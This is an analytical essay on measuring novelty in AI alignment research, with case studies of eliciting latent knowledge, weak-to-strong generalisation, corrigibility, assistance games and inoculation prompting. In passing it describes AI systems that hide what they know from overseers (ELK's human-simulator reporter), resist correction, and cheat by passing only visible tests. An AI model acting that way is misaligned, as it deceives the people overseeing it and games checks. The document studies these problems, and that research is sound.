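Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, make a more basic objection, that nobody has shown what it means when authors cite a paper without its references. A paper can score (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 with only three later papers citing it. In data from another recent study, Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, while China had 26.9 per cent. Larrègue and Gingras think small research systems may have different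 citing habits, such as replacing well-known international references with local ones.

*Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post, describes a study by Jens Newig and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about the social sciences. High scores there often came from relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignored each other. Interpretability research has had all three problems. If newcomers cite a 2022 paper on language models but not the older probing studies it mentions, because they don't know about them, the 2022 paper looks more disruptive.

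In a small field, a single missing link can greatly change a text's score. In the small network of debate papers, four later papers cite both Irving's paper and Barnes and Christiano's two forum posts of 2020, counted here as one item. Kenton's cites Irving's paper but not the posts. If a database records the link from the posts to Irving's paper, then *F* = 0, *B* = 4 and *R* = 1, and the posts score −0.8, which could place them among the most consolidating texts in the field. If the database ignores hyperlinks, the posts have no references and score 1, which could place them among the most disruptive.

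### Comparing texts

Novelty scores can also use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which Kirchner's team grouped similar texts. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A simple novelty score for a paper *P* is its distance from the closest earlier text *Q*:

novelty(*P*) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(*P*, *Q*).

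If a new paper has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and two older ones have (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and the new paper's score is the smaller one, 0.2. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more. The method needs no citations, so it works for forum posts and on the day a paper comes out.

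In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten scoring systems without human ratings of novelty. They reasoned that a paper is novel only relative to some pool of earlier work, so its score should move in a predictable direction when the pool changes. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the pool should lower its score.

The nearest-text score passed this test almost every time, and 99 per cent of the time when the copy was a paraphrase. But the score fell in only 66 per cent of cases when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and spread them among different papers in the pool. A paper built from several old ideas could therefore get a high score.

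Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, disputed a paper's novelty and cited specific earlier work. Adding the cited work to the pool lowered the nearest-text score in only 25 per cent of cases, because it was usually not the closest work to the paper. But it was seldom far away, and its median rank among the paper's neighbours was eighth.

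Another test compared each paper with papers published after it. A paper should look less novel beside later work, which may have absorbed its ideas, but none of the systems reliably gave this result. The nearest-text score tended to be slightly higher against later papers than against the most recent earlier ones. Liu and Zhai suspect that the systems partly detect when the texts were written. This is a serious problem for dating agendas, because a 2025 paper on an old idea may look new only for its 2025 writing style.

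### How well do experts agree?

A novelty score can't match experts closely if the experts disagree. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer had the same preference 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. These were general preferences, so reviewers might agree more or less often about novelty alone.

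It is hard to tell whether novelty can be scored, because reviewers' opinions of novelty and quality are closely connected. In 2022 and 2023 ICLR asked its reviewers to rate novelty separately. Liu and Zhai took the 100 papers rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. The ratings matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5 per cent of cases.

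This can make an automatic judge look better than it is. One system, RAG-Novelty, searches for related papers and gives a summary of the results to a language model, which rates the new paper. Its ratings correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69. But the correlation hardly changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the search results with those for another paper chosen at random, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The language model was apparently judging the paper's quality from its title and abstract.

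Readers also need to check what an agreement figure measures. *NovBench* (2026) reports substantial agreement among four specialists, with a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the specialists were choosing the better written assessment in each of 100 pairs. They could agree on that and still disagree about whether the paper being assessed was new.

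### Automatic judges against experts

In the main part of their study, Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own recent preprints. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people. Three language models then rated the same ideas, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty or any other quality. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

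Bao's team also made 5,000 pairs of ideas and tested whether existing methods could pick the one the scientist had considered more novel. The methods did about as well as chance. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings was right 69 per cent of the time in biology and 64 per cent in social science, so the ratings contain a pattern that a model can learn. It is unclear whether this result would carry over to alignment, because the study left out arXiv and so included little or no machine learning. The existing methods used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

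Language models have often overrated novelty. In *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), they gave papers the highest novelty score regardless of the experts' scores. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), language-model judges strongly preferred research questions written by language models, while specialists preferred those from real papers and found them less obvious.

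*NoveltyScope* (October 2026) describes a system that finds related papers and compares their contributions before choosing one of five levels of novelty. Its average error was as low as 1.16 levels, compared with 1.68 for a method that used only embeddings. But always choosing the middle level would give an average error of 1.2 if the five levels were equally common.

The largest comparison with experts so far is the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research*). Thirty teams tried to predict the ratings. The winner, LENS, from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, uses a language model to examine a paper's full text and references. Ben Steyn, one of the organisers, said that a computer can detect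 the experts' consensus "more reliably than a given human can".

Steyn's claim is plausible, since one person's rating is very noisy and a good prediction of the average could easily be closer to the consensus. But winning shows only that LENS did better than its rivals. Its target was also expert opinion, which reflects any gaps in the experts' knowledge. If they had never heard of sparse coding, they would probably rate a paper that reinvented it as novel, and a system that predicted their ratings perfectly would make the same mistake.

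### Looking for the earlier work

The instructions experts receive also affect what they notice. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a total of 50 research proposals and papers written by language models, and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the sources. The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote those earlier papers to check the experts' claims.

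Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another six had such a score, but it was unconfirmed because the earlier authors could not be reached. Including them would bring the total to 36 per cent. One proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to a "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the rest of its method matched too. Reviewers in a previous study had rated that proposal for novelty without noticing the match.

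Telling people to presume plagiarism could make them see too much of it, and the earlier authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The 24 per cent figure already takes those reductions into account. It shows that experts can miss a close precursor when they rate a document's novelty without searching for one, but because the documents were AI-written, it doesn't measure how often alignment researchers repeat earlier work.

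Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection on 480 proposals they had made by disguising existing papers. Two language models recognised the copying about 89 per cent of the time when given both the proposal and its source, but only 51 and 69 per cent of the time when they had to search for the source first. The models were from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

### What happens with alignment work?

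Alignment research has several features that cause trouble for these scores.

| Feature | Unusual combinations | Disruption index | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reference list | A few references decide the score | No recorded references gives a score of 1 | Little effect |
| Forum post | Posts have no journal | Databases usually omit posts and their links | Works if the pool includes posts |
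| New words for an old idea | Misleading if the authors cite a different literature | Too high if later authors stop citing the old work | Too high |
| Old words for a new idea | No direct effect | Too low if later authors keep citing the old work | Too low |
| Very recent work | Works | No useful score yet | Works |

A post that links to five papers has only ten pairs of references, so its 10th percentile is roughly the value for its most unusual pair. One stray citation could make the post look novel.

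The disruption index has the most trouble with recent work. The standard version uses five years of citations, and in December 2026 only papers from 2021 or earlier have had that long to collect them. Most of the field turned to language models after 2021, so the standard version can't yet score the agendas people argue about most. A shorter period would help, but the score would then depend on fewer citations.

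Text comparison handles recent work and forum posts better, but word choice directly affects its scores. Olah's distinction between composition and superposition would probably score too low, because a text about it has to use much of the same vocabulary as older work on distributed representations. An ordinary probing study described in the language of circuits would probably score too high.

### A paper's novelty and an agenda's

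Even a perfectly accurate novelty score for a paper would not show whether its agenda is new. Li and colleagues proved new results about debate in 2026, but the debate agenda began in 2018. Conversely, someone could call learning from human feedback a new alignment agenda even though its 2017 paper used a known approach.

Averaging the scores of an agenda's papers makes the problem worse, because an agenda would look less original the more people worked on it. Suppose its first paper scores 0.9 and each later one scores 0.2 because it resembles the first. The average is 0.9 with no later papers, 0.27 with nine, and about 0.21 with 99. Using only the highest score avoids this, but then one badly recorded reference list or one oddly worded post can decide the result.

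It is better to score a short description of the agenda's central idea, written before the search begins. The pool of texts has to suit the question. To test the sceptic's claim, it should contain only texts public before 1 January 2019, including texts from other fields, where debate and activation steering had their closest precursors. To check whether anyone had proposed the idea for alignment, a pool of alignment texts is enough. The same description could get a low score against the first pool and a high one against the second, and both scores could be right.

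The resulting number still has to be compared with a baseline, because wording changes over the years. A historian could use recent papers to write similar descriptions of agendas that everyone accepts are older than 2019, then score those against the same pool. If activation steering were 0.30 from its nearest neighbour and the known old agendas averaged 0.29, the score would give no reason to call activation steering new.

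### Using a score alongside a reader

The list of neighbours behind a score is more useful than the score. In Liu and Zhai's 197 disputes, about half of the works that reviewers named were among the paper's eight nearest neighbours, and more than half were among the nearest twenty. But the pools had only one or two thousand papers on a single topic. Searching all earlier research would be harder, so the judge should also follow references and ask people from related fields.

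For each likely precursor, the judge can list which parts of the central idea it contains and which it lacks. A language model can help, since recognising a match is easier for it than finding one. Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty, a system that compares a paper's contributions with earlier work and cites its evidence. It correctly identified 76 to 78 per cent of papers whose claims they had scattered through the pool, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Readers can check such evidence, unlike a bare rating.

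Scores can also help decide which judgements to check. If a judge calls an agenda new but its description is very close to a text from 2015, somebody should read that text before accepting the judgement. A high novelty score is a weaker reason to change a judge's mind, because the search may have missed an earlier paper, or that paper may describe the same idea in different words.

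## Where does refinement end and a new agenda begin?

An agenda's central idea can change while people are still working on it. The sceptic of 2022 allowed for this by saying that some old agendas had "morphed", but counting agendas that way requires deciding how much change produces a new one. Philosophers of science have asked the same question about physics and biology, and three of them gave answers that lead to different counts.

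### Three accounts of what stays the same

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought of a research programme as a sequence of theories with the same hard core, a set of central claims that researchers have decided not to give up. They surround the core with a protective belt of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* uses Newton's mechanics as an example. To predict a planet's path with Newton's laws, an astronomer also has to assume where the planets are and how heavy they are. If the planet strays from that path, a Newtonian keeps the laws and looks for another body that could be pulling on it.

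On this account, a change to the belt is a refinement and a change to the core starts a new programme. The lecture slides *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's website, distinguish change within a programme from change in a field's whole collection of programmes, and the sceptic was asking about the second.

To find an agenda's core, a coder can look at what researchers kept after a setback. After Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could hide an error in a long argument, theorists changed the rules of debate but kept the two competing debaters and the weaker judge. By that test, debate has been one agenda since 2018. The test is harder to apply to an agenda that has never had a serious setback, because its researchers have not had to choose what to keep.

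Lakatos also distinguished progressive programmes, which successfully predict new facts, from degenerating ones. The distinction is about quality, so a programme that starts to degenerate is still the same programme.

As PhilPapers' *research programs* explains, Lakatos did not allow the core to change, but Larry Laudan did. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan described research traditions, whose members share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. They treat some of these assumptions as beyond question, but the ones they treat this way can change over time. Suppose a tradition starts with assumptions A, B, C and D and replaces one at each step, so that it next has B, C, D and E. Each version shares three of its four assumptions with the one before, but after four steps the tradition has E, F, G and H, none of which it started with.

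In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher of biology David Hull treated scientific ideas as lineages, like species. A later idea belongs to the same lineage as an earlier one if the people who held it got it, directly or indirectly, from people who held the earlier one, even if the two ideas share no content. If two groups reach the same idea independently, there are two lineages.

Lakatos's account gives clear boundaries once somebody has written down an agenda's core, but a broader description of the core will merge more agendas. Laudan's account usually gives fewer new agendas, since a tradition can survive the loss of any single assumption. Hull's account could reduce most of alignment to a few old lineages, because nearly everyone in the field learned from somebody earlier. A coder who uses Hull's account has to count branches, as biologists do when one species becomes two, and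 decide when a branch has separated from the rest.

### The diamond in the vault

The sceptic called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) a different take on scalable oversight. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, introduced the agenda under that name in December 2021.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People say which predicted videos they like, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they would rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look fine.

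The predictor must in some sense have information about the picture, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. ELK is the problem of getting that information to people. The obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

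Unfortunately, two very different reporters would pass this training. If someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, a *direct translator* answers by translating the predictor's representation of what happened into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
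| A thief took it, and people can tell | No | No |
| A thief took it and hid the theft perfectly | No | Yes |

The training data covers only the first two rows, because people would label the third incorrectly. Both reporters get a perfect score on this data, so training does not favor the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes in the easy cases, the simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

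ARC studied the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for any plausible situation in which it would fail. For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters, since translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a whole person. The breaker replies that a translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while a simulator's depends only on the person, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is big enough.

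The builder can penalise slow reporters instead, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker replies that imitating a person may be fairly quick on the training data. None of the proposals worked in the worst case, though Christiano and colleagues thought several were worth developing.

### How ELK differs from amplification and debate

Before 2021, Christiano had worked on scalable oversight mainly through amplification and debate.

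| | Amplification and debate | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People cannot judge a model's answer or action without help | A model knows something important and does not report it |
| Main assumption | With enough AI help, people can understand whatever matters | Some of the model's knowledge may be out of people's reach at any reasonable cost |
| Method | Break a hard question into parts that people can judge | Train a reporter on the model's internal calculations and penalise the wrong kind |
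| Failure | The process approves a bad answer | The model gives a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, while knowing better |

The rows in this table are not equally far apart. The two problems are close, and the assumptions conflict.

### The case that it is the same agenda

Researchers had posed much of the ELK problem by 2016. In a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor et al. (2016) asked how to train a system to take actions that help an overseer assess its performance accurately, a problem they called informed oversight. Another of their eight topics was how to give a system goals about the world and not just its sensor readings, which is the difficulty with the vault's camera.

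Christiano had also made the problem part of amplification. *Towards formalizing universality* defines universality as the property of being better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano believed that amplification's safety depended largely on whether amplified overseers had this property. An overseer that had it would already know whatever the model knew about the diamond. ELK can therefore look like an old condition for amplification's success that ARC then studied separately.

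The history supports this reading. Christiano and colleagues explained that ARC was working on ELK because Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the worst ones would remain even if those methods worked well. They also planned to combine a solution with amplification. Asked what they would do if handed a powerful AI with little warning, they recommended pushing debate and amplification as far as possible to improve the reporter's training data. ELK and the earlier methods clearly form one lineage on Hull's account, and on Laudan's they belong to a tradition that dropped one assumption and kept most of the others.

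### The case that it is a new one

Christiano and colleagues assumed that debate and amplification do everything their supporters hope for, and concluded that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would still be unsolved. With those methods, AI assistants help people learn through hypotheses, experiments and explanations, much as in ordinary science. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which may reach some knowledge with far less compute. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. The AI guarding the vault in ELK's main example might then exploit a fact about transistors that no assistant people had the compute to train had discovered, and they would never hear of it.

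This is strong evidence for a new agenda, because complete success on the old one would leave the new problem open. It also shows that ARC had abandoned an assumption that amplification depends on, that people with enough help can keep up with the model. If that assumption is the earlier work's hard core, in Lakatos's sense, then ELK has a different core.

The tools also differ. A debate judge only needs to read what the debaters write, whereas ARC's proposals penalise a reporter based on which of the predictor's internal calculations it uses. Christiano and colleagues described their approach as extremely closely related to interpretability. The work also soon became a separate line of research. The LessWrong topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists Christiano's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, published less than a year after the first report, which looks for answers that a model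 reached by an abnormal internal route. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents ELK as one of the research group's projects and credits ARC with identifying the problem. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland listed ARC's problem as "inaccessible information", not as scalable oversight.

One weakness in the argument is that the reply to debate and amplification depends partly on how much computation they need. ARC wanted a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the unsafe system. The LessWrong post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* asks whether this is the main objection. If it is, the older methods might solve ELK for someone with unlimited computing power, and ELK would look more like a demand for efficiency than a separate problem.

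ARC made another argument that depends less on the resources required. Even if people could simply adopt the best available model of the world, as one speculative proposal suggests, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they would still have to work out which of its parts to ask about.

### The older ancestor

ELK has a good claim to be new compared with amplification and debate, but a much weaker one compared with ontology identification, which MIRI's researchers had studied for years. ARC wrote in its announcement that the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of the problem.

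Christiano and colleagues credited MIRI with being interested in the problem long before they were. The earliest write-up they knew of was Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. They wrote that ARC differed in wanting correct answers only in clear cases, such as a stolen diamond, while earlier writers had often worried about strange borderline ones. ARC also concentrated on models trained by gradient descent, though Christiano and colleagues thought this was mostly a difference in framing.

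But Christiano and colleagues did not think ELK and ontology identification were the same problem. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or only 5, and ELK also has to deal with models that have developed goals or learning methods of their own. The sceptic could have made a better case by naming ontology identification as the ancestor, although it may cover only a small part of ELK.

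Suppose ELK's central idea is to train a model to report what it knows in terms people understand, so that they can judge plans they cannot check themselves.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 2011 | De Blanc's paper | 2011 to 2016 |
| First statement | June 2020 | Christiano's essay *Inaccessible information* | 2016 to December 2021 |
| First paper | December 2021 | Christiano, Cotra and Xu | December 2021 |
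| First team | April 2021 | ARC opens | April to December 2021 |

In his 2011 paper, De Blanc asked how an agent should carry its goals over to a new model of the world, so the paper covers translation but not reporting. A reader who requires both could choose informed oversight, from 2016, as both the precursor and the first statement. The 2020 essay is a better choice for the first statement, because in it Christiano described models that know facts people cannot check and asked how to get at those facts. The possible dates for the first statement therefore fall on both sides of the 2019 line, while the agenda's paper and team are both clearly later.

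### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The builder's first proposal in the ELK game was to train on questions that people can answer and hope the model does well on the rest. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI ran an experiment on something very similar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues asked what happens when a weak supervisor trains a much stronger model. Nobody could test this with people and a superhuman AI, so they used a small language model in place of the people:

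1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers.
2. They had it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor).

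If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only repeated its supervisor's answers would recover none.

When a model about as good as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. This raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent and brought performance close to that of GPT-3.5. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the stronger model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

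These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways the experiment was easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, while a future model may know things that nobody has written down. A future model may also be much better at imitating people's mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's, and a student that learned to imitate people this way would be a human simulator.

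### What happened to the idea

OpenAI broke up the team behind the experiment in May 2024, but researchers elsewhere took up the subject, and much of the later work is theory. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) connects the subject with weak supervision, an older branch of machine learning that trains models on cheap, unreliable labels. It showed that existing weak supervision theory could not explain why strong students correct some of their supervisor's errors and do well on kinds of examples the supervisor did not label.

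*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to what the training rewards. If training goes on for too long, the student starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The paper also extends an earlier result about tasks where the answer is a number. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

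If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The assumptions rule out a student that disagrees by being wrong in new ways. Roughly, they require that the student can represent the right answer and comes as close to the supervisor as its knowledge allows.

The meaning of "weak-to-strong" has also changed. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses it for a weaker learner that improves with imperfect supervision "from a stronger source", which is the reverse of OpenAI's arrangement. The usage still makes some sense, because the labels are weak and the student improves on them, but anyone classifying papers by the term would put two opposite set-ups in one agenda.

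### Is it a refinement of scalable oversight?

Both kinds of work address the problem of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are, and their experiments are similar. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. It tests a model that is more capable than ordinary people at some task but less reliable than experts. Non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers check the results against an expert standard. OpenAI's experiment also has a weak supervisor, a more capable model and a set of correct answers that the supervisor does not see.

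Bowman and colleagues tried to improve the human supervisors' judgements by giving them a language model as an assistant, whereas Burns and colleagues left the weak supervisor's judgements as they were and relied on the student model to generalise correctly despite the mistakes. Either approach could therefore fail while the other worked. OpenAI treated the two as separate when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It described AI help with evaluation as scalable oversight and listed the study of generalisation as an additional aim.

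Weak-to-strong generalisation can therefore reasonably be called a new agenda, alongside debate and amplification. It most resembles ELK. Both ask how to get a model to use what it knows when the training labels reflect only what people know, and both fail if the model learns to imitate people. ARC looked for a method that would work in the worst case, however unlikely, while OpenAI measured what usually happens.

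Suppose the central idea is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and rely on it to do better than the supervisor.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 1988 | Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, on learning from noisy examples | Unknown to 2017 |
| First statement | December 2021 | The builder's first proposal in the ELK report | 2021 to December 2023 |
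| First paper | December 2023 | Burns and colleagues | December 2023 |
| First team | July 2023 | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team | July to December 2023 |

Angluin and Laird showed that a program can learn a rule correctly even if a fraction of the labels are flipped at random. A weak model's mistakes are not random, so a stricter reader could choose a later precursor, such as Snorkel, a 2017 system that trains models on labels from rough rules. The date of the first statement is also open to dispute. ARC's version used only questions that people would answer correctly, so a reader who thinks the supervisor has to make mistakes could date the first statement to 2023. In either case, the agenda is newer than 2019 unless having a precursor is enough to make it old.

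### If new directions come from old ones

Some alignment researchers think new directions usually appear while people iterate on old ones. Christiano's route to ELK fits this view. It began with the worry that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. That led to proposals for learning what such an agent knows without building it, and then to the question of how people could use that knowledge if it was expressed in unfamiliar concepts. Each step was a natural response to the last. If every agenda grows this way, no single step turns an old agenda into a new one, and any line between them will be partly arbitrary.

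We shouldn't expect a precise boundary between a refinement and a new agenda, but we can still count new agendas. Suppose someone classifies ten recent agendas and finds four clearly new, three clearly refinements, and three in between. The number of new agendas is then between four and seven. That range is wide, but it rules out both the claim that there are "basically no new agendas" and the claim that the field has "completely changed".

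A series of small steps can link agendas with very different aims. De Blanc, working on ontology identification in 2011, asked how an agent should redefine its goals when its picture of the world changes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, working on weak-to-strong generalisation, measured how well one language model learns from another's error-prone labels. ELK is close to both, so merging each agenda with its neighbour would place the OpenAI experiment in an agenda from 2011. Laudan could accept both as stages of one tradition, since he never required the last stage to resemble the first. For a count with a fixed cutoff, it is better to compare a recent agenda directly with each agenda from before the cutoff and ignore the steps between them.

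### A scoring sheet

The coder writes a one-sentence description of each agenda, then compares the later one with an earlier one by answering four questions. Each answer gets 0, 1 or 2 points, which the coder multiplies by the question's weight.

| Question | Weight | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the earlier agenda fully succeeded, would the later one's problem remain? | 3 | No | In part | Yes |
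| Could either one fail while the other worked? | 3 | No, they would fail together | In some cases | Yes, easily |
| Do they depend on the same main assumption about AI or people? | 2 | Yes | One weakens or extends it | No |
| Do they use the same methods? | 1 | Yes | Some | No |

The highest possible total is 18. A total of 6 or less suggests a refinement, 12 or more suggests a new agenda, and anything in between is undecided. Below is one reasonable set of scores for the cases above, with a 2025 version of debate included as a check.

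| Later agenda | Earlier agenda | Problem | Failure | Assumption | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Debate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ELK | Amplification and debate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| ELK | Ontology identification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Scalable oversight | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | ELK | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
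| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Ontology identification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

An agenda's verdict depends on its lowest total against any agenda from before the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 January 2019, ELK scores 10, which leaves it undecided, and weak-to-strong generalisation scores 12, which barely counts as new. A coder who thought that weak-to-strong generalisation and debate would fail together in some cases would subtract 3 points, making the verdict undecided. Two people should therefore score each pair independently and record the range if they disagree.

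The first two questions matter most because they affect what a funder gets from supporting both agendas. If one success would solve both problems, or one discovery would rule out both approaches, the second agenda adds little to the chance that something works. The main assumption comes next. It is the closest thing to Lakatos's hard core, but researchers often leave it unstated, so a coder may guess it wrongly. Methods matter least because researchers change them all the time without thinking they have started a new agenda.

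People, organisations and names do not count towards whether an agenda is new, but the coder should record them for readers who prefer Hull's account. If they counted, an established researcher like Christiano could hardly ever start a new agenda, and a newcomer could start one by renaming an old idea.

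## How much does the count change with the rule?

Seven agendas already have four dates each: learning from human feedback, debate, mechanistic interpretability, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), weak-to-strong generalisation, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. Five more, some old and some very recent, bring the total to twelve, which is enough to see which choices change the count a lot and which hardly affect it.

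### Corrigibility and assistance games

MIRI announced a paper on "a new problem area" called corrigibility in *New paper* (2014), a post of 18 October 2014. The paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), asks that a system accept correction and not manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that any new systems it builds be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop in January 2015, so dating it by the workshop instead of the announcement would make it three months younger.

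Only the name "corrigible", which Robert Miles suggested in May 2014, was new that year. Soares and colleagues relied on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and that goal. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, later one of their co-authors, proposed compensating a system for a shutdown so that it would gain nothing by preventing one. Because this was already a proposal for controlling AI, 2010 is the best date for the first statement. A generous reader could date the precursor to 1960, when Norbert Wiener warned about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively".

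Assistance games is the current name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley agenda in which only the person knows the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game that June in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of value alignment, so their paper is both the agenda's first statement and its first paper. The first team followed within three months, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 for its launch on 29 August.

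Later papers disagree about who introduced the idea. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits both a 2014 article by Alan Fern's team and the 2016 paper, while *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions only the name from 2016. But the precursor dates from 2007, when Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* at a conference. In their model, an assistant watches someone pursue a hidden goal, estimates what the goal is, and chooses actions that reduce the total cost of reaching it. The 2014 article is a longer journal version with the same title.

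Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard Fern's model as a special case of their 2016 game. The important difference is that Fern's team treated the person as part of the environment, whereas in the game the person is a player who may choose to teach. One of the 2016 examples shows why this matters. A person values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*, and only the person knows *θ*. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

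If *θ* is 0.52, someone who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that *θ* is above one half. If it started out treating every value as equally likely, its estimate is now about 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. But the person could make one of each, worth 1, to show that the two are almost equally valuable. A robot that understands this signal makes 50 of each, worth 50, which raises the combined value of what they make from 47.84 to 51. A reader who thinks this incentive to teach is the central idea could say that assistance games had no precursor before 2016, but the agenda is older than 2019 whether or not the reader takes that view.

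### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two groups released papers on inoculation prompting on the same day. In one of them, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written in all-capitals Spanish. Normally the model picks up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction makes Spanish less surprising during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

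*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to programs that cheat by passing only the test they can see. Explicitly asking for such programs during training made the model cheat less when it wasn't asked to. In four of the five cases examined, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to suppress it better after training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

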